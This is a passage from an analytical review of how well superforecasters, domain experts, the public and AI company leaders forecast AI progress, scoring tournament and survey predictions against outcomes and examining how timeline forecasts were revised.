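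The review also examined the popular claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. The claim comes from a comparison by Goldstein and colleagues, in which the best of about 20 ways of combining forecasts from the Good Judgment Project scored 0.15, against 0.23 for the analysts (lower is better). But the analysts used a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes, and markets with few traders tend to do worse than a well-designed average of stated probabilities. When the project's forecasters also used a market, the two groups did about equally well. A simple average of the forecasters' answers did notably worse than the analysts.

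The review at first repeated a mistake about who the forecasters were. A reader pointed out that the project's winning method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only group. After that, technicalities and colleagues said they knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market. Another commenter doubted that the analysts counted as experts, because analysts specialise and someone who studies the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

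Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the studies in the review didn't include superforecasters, so it was hard to draw conclusions about them. Hatch added that the best results come from using superforecasters and experts together, not from treating the question as one "versus" the other. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the first point is right. It also applies to the COVID-19 studies, because Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are open to anyone and Hypermind chose its skilled forecasters by its own standards. However, studies that don't test superforecasters also can't support the claim that superforecasters beat experts.

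The evidence for combining experts with skilled generalists is also indirect. McAndrew's later project and the study by Bosse and colleagues found gains from adding human forecasts to computer models, and only when predicting cases. Sell and colleagues found that a crowd of experts and skilled generalists outperformed every member, but they didn't report whether it beat a crowd of the same size drawn from one group. Combining the groups should help most when they make different mistakes, but in March 2020 Metaculus and the experts were both too low by about the same factor.

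In Arb's review, technicalities and colleagues gave a 40% probability that expertise could help substantially in complex fields such as machine learning, where a forecaster has to understand how abilities grow with model size. They tentatively proposed looking for competent machine-learning professionals who enjoy forecasting and choosing among them by their track records. The winner of the Hypermind contest had the equivalent combination in public health, but one winner is very little evidence.

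## AI forecasts scored against what happened

By mid-2025, enough AI forecasts had resolved to compare experts with superforecasters. The largest set came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The organisers designed the tournament to reward both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

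The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant's, about the 3rd percentile. Among the other groups, the best and worst differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

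Both groups expected too little of AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

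AI systems reached the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. On the Brier scale, where the worst possible score is 1, the experts' forecast scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95.

*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the first forecasts its author commissioned for MATH and MMLU came due in mid-2022, and that the actual results fell in the far right tail of the predictions. The tournament was just starting then, so its participants could have known that these forecasts had been too low.

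Both the superforecasters and the experts expected too much of climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The AI results alone therefore can't show that the experts had better judgment.

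Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, and such rules do well on both. Using the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

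### Mathematics arrived years early

FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. In LEAP's first waves, in 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. Across the survey, superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

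The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most members. A small play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, came closer. It gave a 16% chance that AI would first reach 80% during 2025 and a 41% chance that it would do so during 2026, or about 57% by the end of 2026. But there are many small markets, so someone looking back will usually find one that did well.

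The panel's coding forecast proved too low even sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

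The forecast was wrong by its own rule, but the result is weaker evidence about ability than it looks. As a reader commented on the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. For a model that solves five of 15 problems, the usual 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate is about 15% to 58%.

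The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. That summer, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*). The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a discussion paper on the future of mathematics, lists both among the problems that mathematicians resolved that year with substantial help from AI.

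AI researchers outside the panel had expected a much longer wait. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a long-standing problem of this kind was about 2054. In the group's survey a year earlier, the median estimates were 27 years for solving such a problem and 22 years for proving theorems fit for a top journal, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The researchers expected only four of that survey's 39 tasks to take more than ten years, including these two and wiring a new home, at 17 years.

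The 28-year gap between the median forecast of 2054 and the result in 2026 exaggerates the error. If the yearly chance is constant, a median 30 years away implies about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. On the same assumption, the panel's 60% by 2040 implies about 7% by September 2026. Explicit short-range forecasts were similar. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only 5% for that year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

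Forecasters had little history to work from. Only one problem had been solved in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year, and a person had solved it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer suggests that one solved problem is little evidence to base a forecast on. The superforecaster replies that the question had not felt harder than others.

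### Which forecasts can fail early

These questions were not chosen at random. Organisers choose things that a test can measure, which AI companies can also train their models on. Todd also compiled his list while arguing that almost everybody was too slow.

Scoring forecasts before their target dates also introduces a bias. A forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 can already have proved too low, but it can't be shown to be too high until 2030. The same is true, until 2040, of a forecast that a Millennium problem will be solved by then. Every long-range forecast settled early will therefore look too slow, even if half of all long-range forecasts eventually prove too fast. A fairer count would use only questions whose dates have passed.

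Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked questions of this kind about the end of that year. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts with the outcomes.

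| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

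The forecasts for two benchmarks were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. These volunteers expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. Months later, with newer evidence, most LEAP members expected a lower score for the end of 2026. Knowing the field's benchmarks, or simply expecting fast progress, helped forecasters more here than being surveyed later.

The same people gave median probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for models acting autonomously, and for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, respectively. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time.

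One participant's scorecard, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, showed forecasts that were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. In January 2026 the same blog published ten new predictions for the year, five at about 80% and five at about 20%, so a calibrated forecaster should expect five to come true. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) counted a game of Pokémon and the hardest Olympiad problem as done, a simple story game as probably done, and a publishable mathematics paper as done in spirit. That makes four, with more than four months left in the year. Planned Obsolescence (2026) estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected, but the probabilities may still turn out to be well calibrated. It also acknowledged that the milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier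 for AI too.

### Adoption, revenue and politics

Some of the errors in forecasts of real-world AI use began with an old number in the question. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. LEAP had shown its members a starting value of 2% for work hours. Murphy and colleagues later used 4.1%, the midpoint of a revised estimate that ran from 1.6% to 6.6%. Someone who saw 2% and answered 4% expected use to double, while an increase from 4.1% to 5.7% is growth of about 40%. If these figures measure the same thing, panelists underestimated how much people already used AI and overestimated how fast its use would grow.

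The AI Digest's revenue question had a similar fault. Its starting rate of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's figures from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the rate at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the newer base, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because forecasters didn't expect revenue to grow nearly fivefold in a year. Superforecasters' estimates were still too low in 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by December, and Todd says the companies passed $100 billion in July.

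Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. They deserve some credit, because rapid progress on benchmarks could have led them to predict mass unemployment. But the "no change" rule would have produced the same forecast.

Political and cultural forecasts have more often overestimated change. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, which was smaller than Kokotajlo feared, and an internet split into ideological camps, which didn't happen. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he co-wrote, predicted that China would centralise its AI companies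 by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. A forecaster's good record on benchmarks gives policymakers little reason to trust their forecasts of how governments will react.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster capability progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. It underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

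### Company leaders

Todd judges that the heads of AI companies were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly so. In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, with AI researchers in between. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the company heads expected within six months took six to 18 months.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it has settled, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold came true. Three of the four failed predictions came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth came from the researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted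 that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they treat lateness differently. A prediction that comes true nine months late is a failure in the ledger and a near miss for Todd. Todd's measure is more useful for deciding whether to prepare at all, since preparing nine months early does little harm, but someone who has to hire or dismiss staff by a certain date is better served by the ledger's.

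Neither measure supports ranking the leaders as forecasters. They rarely state probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them to compare with the panel's. They can also see their own unreleased models, and they have products to sell. Todd fitted the six-to-18-month rule to the same period it describes, and one burst of unusually fast progress would make any optimistic forecaster look accurate. The leaders' largest forecast, as reported by Murphy and colleagues, is that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, and it is still unresolved.

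Some bold predictions succeeded outright. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

### One miss or many

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, and notes that some experts deny there is a problem. A good argument for their view is that AI outcomes rise together. If a new training method improves models at mathematics, coding and office work at once, a forecaster who didn't foresee it will guess too low on every question, and all those misses will come from one mistake.

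A standard formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a forecaster answers n questions, the errors all have the same variance, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The average error is then as uncertain as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Twenty misses would carry the information of about two. Adding questions hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. With a correlation of 0.1, the 20 questions would count as about seven.

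Nobody knows the real correlation between forecast errors, ρ in the formula. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, perhaps because one underlying capability drives them. But even if scores moved together perfectly, forecasters could allow for that and make unrelated errors. One year of results isn't enough to estimate ρ either, because a surprise that affected every question would look the same as a persistent bias.

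Todd's account of 2025 supports the defence. AI had begun to improve faster after 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the new pace would last. Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, so this one uncertainty made many forecasts too low. Todd also describes mistakenly treating a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equivalent to a rise from 2% to 4%, when the equivalent rise would have been from 10% to 20%. That error would also affect many questions at once, but it isn't bad luck. The formula shows how few mistakes there may have been, not whether they were excusable.

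Even if correlated misses are counted as one, that miss can be large. If the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would occur. Correlation raises this to at most about 1 in 43, because the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold at 2.3%. For the experts, the chance rises from about 1 in 500 to at most 1 in 12, so correlation is a much better defence of their forecasts than of the superforecasters'. These figures treat each group's probabilities as if one person had given them.

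The misses also recurred over time. Forecasts from 2021 proved too slow by 2022, as did the tournament's 2022 forecasts by 2025 and most of LEAP's scored capability forecasts from 2025 by the autumn of 2026. These periods barely overlap, so a surprise in one doesn't explain the next. But if forecasters' medians were equally likely to be too high or too low, they would still be too slow three times in a row one time in eight. The interest-rate simulations also showed that rational people can err repeatedly in the same direction while they are still learning a new trend.

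The size of the misses is stronger evidence than their number. Suppose each of the three periods had produced one surprise with a prior probability of 10%. Three in a row would then be a 1-in-1,000 event. But observers picked out the surprises afterwards, from many questions. If each period had ten independent questions, each with a 10% chance of a surprise, the chance of at least one surprise in a given period would be 65%, and the chance of at least one in all three would be 28%. This defence of the forecasters requires the questions to be largely independent, so it can't be combined with the earlier defence that the questions are so strongly correlated that ten of them count as one.

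Progress was also uneven across tasks, so a single error about overall speed can't explain the forecasting misses. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score and underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points in the same year. Planned Obsolescence found that progress was well ahead of its predictions in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics but were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

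### Whether any group keeps its lead

Correlation between the results also weakens the case for the experts. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave each of the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results are independent, these ratios multiply to favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the results are so correlated that they amount to one result of typical strength, the ratio is 2.8 to 1, which is not enough reason to stop asking superforecasters.

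LEAP offers little more help in deciding whose forecasts to trust. Its experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress, which has usually been the right direction so far. On the time-horizon question in the spring of 2026, though, the superforecasters were six minutes closer. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave such similar answers that the results provide no reason to prefer one kind of expert.

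The public's disadvantage is more consistent. Its members were well behind in the tournament, and in LEAP their forecasts were lower than the experts' on FrontierMath and time horizons. But they are not always the most cautious group. In LEAP, the median member of the public expected three companies with five or fewer employees to have each reported a value of $10 billion by 2031, while the experts said 2032 and the superforecasters 2033.

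The most consistent difference between groups across studies is how much AI progress they expect. Company leaders usually expect the most, followed by volunteers who follow AI closely, experts, superforecasters and the public. Accuracy on capabilities followed roughly the same order during a period when AI progressed faster than most forecasts. If progress slowed, much of that accuracy ranking could reverse, as it did between experts and superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture.

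Beliefs about the distant future have not helped identify accurate forecasters either. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. But the scores were based on 38 questions, so noise would hide a weak relationship. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 also predicted 2025 outcomes about as well as those who expected it later.

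The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The superforecasters will score better by 0.008 on the Brier scale if he has not, and the experts will score better by 0.15 if he has. One "yes" would therefore outweigh 18 "no" results on questions with the same forecasts.

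## How AI forecasts were revised after capability jumps

Most long-range AI forecasts have not resolved, but forecasters have already revised many of them, some by decades. Even before the outcome is known, a revision can reveal a mistake if the forecaster could have predicted the revision, or if it is too large or too small for the evidence. To check for such mistakes, researchers need forecasts of the same event from the same people at different times, which most records of AI forecasts don't include.

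### Surveys of different researchers

The longest record is a survey of AI researchers that began in 2016. The organisers repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Some of them forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, and the result was a 50% chance by 2047, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey*. That date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, whereas between 2016 and 2022 it had moved only from 2061 to 2060. The date for full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation, became 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

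| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Wait from survey to median | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 38 to 24 years (−37%) | 1.8% to 2.8% |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 142 to 93 years (−35%) | 0.5% to 0.7% |

Both revisions shortened the wait by a little over a third, although one was 48 years and the other 13. The last column assumes that the yearly chance is constant. If so, the 2023 medians imply a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. Korzekwa et al. report the same years in the journal version of the paper, so the assumption fits the answers well.

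The 2022 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an implied 37% chance of arriving by 2047, compared with 50% in 2023. The chance of full automation by 2116 also rose by 13 percentage points. A revision of this size by a single forecaster would not necessarily indicate an error, because a 37% forecast can have up to a 74% chance of reaching 50% at some point.

Comparing the median dates understates how much forecasts changed between 2016 and 2022. Someone who gave a median of 2061 in 2016, and assumed a constant yearly chance of HLMI, should have said 2067 in 2022 just because HLMI had not arrived. The 2022 median of 2060 was therefore about seven years earlier than expected from the passage of time alone. Measured the same way, the median moved 14 years earlier over the next 14 months, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

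Some of that shift could have come from asking different people. The 2022 survey went to authors at two machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more publication venues. If authors from the original two still had a median of 2060 and made up half of the new sample, authors from the other four would have needed a median of about 2040 to bring the combined date to 2047. So large a difference between neighbouring research communities seems unlikely, so beliefs probably did change, but a smaller difference could explain a few of the 13 years. Comparing only authors from the original two venues would remove most of this doubt.

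Response rates are a smaller concern. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier, so their underrepresentation made the combined date slightly too late. This bias affects the change in forecasts between surveys only if their response rate also changed.

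Changes in wording explain little of the shift, because the organisers kept the questions nearly the same. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) leaves much of a separate 2019 survey out of the comparison because that survey had changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But wording has a large effect within each survey, where some participants gave probabilities for fixed years and others gave years for fixed probabilities. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that such differences can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the whole revision. The organisers used both forms each time, so most of this effect should cancel out between surveys, but it makes any single date hard to take literally.

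The statistical analysis adds further uncertainty. The organisers fit a continuous curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgment (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The 2047 date is where the average of the fitted curves reaches 50%, not the date the median researcher gave.

### Why full automation came 69 years later

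The gap between the two milestones is harder to explain than the revision. In 2023 the median forecast for full automation was 69 years later than the median for HLMI. But full automation should come no later than HLMI, because once HLMI exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and so can do every job.

Sarma and colleagues say full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But the survey asked when all occupations would become "fully automatable", which concerns what is possible, not what employers would do. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. The answers may differ because people think of software when asked about "every task" but of plumbers and surgeons when asked about "every occupation".

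The answers were no more consistent in proportion than in 2022, although the gap between them had shrunk from 104 years. In 2022, researchers expected the wait for full automation to be 3.7 times the wait for HLMI, and in 2023 they expected it to be 3.9 times as long. They had become more optimistic about the speed of AI, but their answers to the two questions still disagreed. A policymaker's choice between the questions changes the forecast date far more than a year of rapid AI progress did.

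### A survey published 21 months late

The organisers ran their next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described 2047 as the latest estimate from a large expert survey, although researchers had answered a newer survey more than a year earlier.

Todd reports only one median from the 2024 survey that can be compared with the 2023 survey, the date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem. It moved from about 2050 to 2054. The surveys were fourteen months apart, which would account for about one year of that delay, so researchers had become, if anything, slightly less optimistic about mathematics. The results came out in the same month as OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

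Todd's article gives no HLMI date from the 2024 survey, so it doesn't show whether the 13-year revision continued or reversed. The mathematics result shows that a large revision to the overall date in one year need not carry over to a particular task in the next. Forecasters may also have underreacted to AI's rapid progress in mathematics during 2024.

### The same panelists nine months apart

LEAP avoids the problem of changing respondents. In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, and again in its eighth, panelists forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They used forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each panelist assigned probabilities to the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the average level these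 implied.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' mean in the spring of 2026 was almost the same as the experts' mean nine months earlier. The public's mean rose less, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. That level also replaced "technology of the decade" as the superforecasters' most common choice.

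The averages conceal a lot of individual movement. Of the 264 people, about 40 (15%) moved up by more than one level and about 29 (11%) moved down by more than one. If each of those 69 had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in four, so the count of large moves is weak evidence that the panel became more optimistic.

The means are better evidence that opinions changed. If individual changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.9, since 26% of them were larger than one level. If experts and superforecasters also returned in proportion to their numbers on the panel, there were about 224 experts and 40 superforecasters. The standard errors would then be about 0.06 for the experts' rise of 0.20 and 0.14 for the superforecasters' rise of 0.39. Both rises are probably real changes of opinion, although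 people who dropped out might have moved differently.

A single revision on one question can't show whether the panelists moved far enough, however many people took part. A rise of 0.20 would be reasonable for somebody who thought that AI had arrived early but that its effects by 2040 would depend mainly on how fast companies adopted it.

Two things could explain why forecasts moved in both directions: careful people interpreted the same events differently, or people could not remember how they had used the scale the previous summer. Asking some of them again after a week would help distinguish these explanations, since there is usually little real news in a week.

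Panelists in the eighth wave also seemed reluctant to extend recent progress far ahead. At the pace implied by the median expert's forecast for the end of 2026, the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. Yet the median expert gave only a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The corresponding years were 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, but the gap between the experts' dates is large enough to suggest that many of them expected growth to slow sharply after 2026.

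The panel's ninth wave opened on 19 May 2026, eight days after the eighth closed. It asked mainly about risks, so it provides no third set of answers to the impact question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts conditional on the speed of AI progress, which will make later revisions easier to judge. The median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 5% if it was rapid.

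Those answers imply roughly how much an expert should revise their overall forecast when their view of AI progress changes. Ignoring scenarios between rapid and slow progress, an expert who gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80% should have an overall forecast of 1.8%. If new models raised the chance of rapid progress to 40%, the forecast should rise only to 2.6%. A large change in expectations about the speed of AI can therefore justify a small change in a forecast about its consequences, which is another reason not to interpret the modest rise on Silver's scale as underreaction.

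### Forecasters who explained their revisions

A few forecasters publish their dates repeatedly and explain each change. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Their original milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading company, but faster and more cheaply.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both moved their forecasts later during 2025. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2029, which he attributed to an improved model and "slightly slower than expected progress in general". Lifland's median moved from 2030 to early 2032. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed its own more cautious estimate to the AI 2027 project, had said 2032 from the start. As of January 2026, the forecasts were converging on that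 more cautious estimate.

That convergence lasted about three months, until AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians earlier again in April. By then the authors were forecasting when an "automated coder" would arrive. A leading AI company with this system would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By November they were also forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher", which would lead a company to prefer AI alone to a team of the best human researchers without AI.

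| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April revision had several causes. Kokotajlo now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5, was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years of work to one.

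In a rough calculation, the faster doubling time accounts for about three quarters of the change in the forecast. Going from a horizon of 1.5 hours to one of three years, at 2,000 working hours a year, takes 12 doublings, or about 66 months at the old speed and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months. The forecast itself used a model that allows progress to accelerate, so its dates are earlier and its revision was smaller, at about a year and a half.

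The authors gave three reasons for revising their forecast toward faster doubling: METR's revised set of tasks showed a faster trend, newly tested models had continued that trend, and the authors had examined the existing data more closely. Only the new models were evidence of AI progress since the last forecast. The authors were right to use the better set of tasks, but much of their revision corrected an estimate of past progress.

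They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. That is reasonable if those researchers have seen unreleased models, but it double-counts the evidence if they were reacting to the same METR results.

Lifland's median ended up close to where it had been a year earlier, and its swings in between were well within what the movement test allows. If Lifland's uncertainty about the date had a standard deviation of five years, its variance was 25, while two swings of up to two years each give a total squared movement of at most 8. This comparison is approximate because the milestone changed.

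FutureSearch moved its forecast less, from 2032 to 2031. Its post lists events that resembled the scenario, including the US government's dispute with Anthropic and the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. FutureSearch also admits that a story is hard to score, because nobody can count how many of its details were right. Readers tend to notice the details that came true, so revising by only one year seems sensible.

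By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected the two errors that had made earlier forecasts too low. Todd forecast an 80% time horizon of six hours for the end of 2026, nearly twice the panel's medians. Todd judges the later forecasts more accurate, though there are few of them.

### One report and a large revision

The AI Futures Project's August update moved its dates only slightly earlier. The group made a much larger revision in November, mainly because of a METR report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate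 all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, their model had given the observed speed-up a less than 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group. To see what the speed-up implied, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, three months away.

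Keeping only the futures that match the estimate treats it as exact, but METR had said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace wouldn't be surprising. In a simplified case, a forecaster gives a 96% chance that AI is speeding up progress 1.2-fold and a 4% chance that it is doing so 1.7-fold. If METR's range covers about two standard deviations on either side, an estimate of 1.7 is roughly 7.5 times as likely under the faster possibility. The forecaster should then raise the probability of the faster possibility from 4% to about 24%, whereas discarding the slower one would raise it to 100%.

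So a forecaster who trusted the model should have revised their forecast by much less than the filtered simulations implied. But an observation with a chance of under 4% is also a reason to doubt the model, so Lifland and colleagues listed possible explanations for its error and tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, while extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Most other methods gave dates in the second half of 2027. Requiring the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May as well as the November one also gave later dates.

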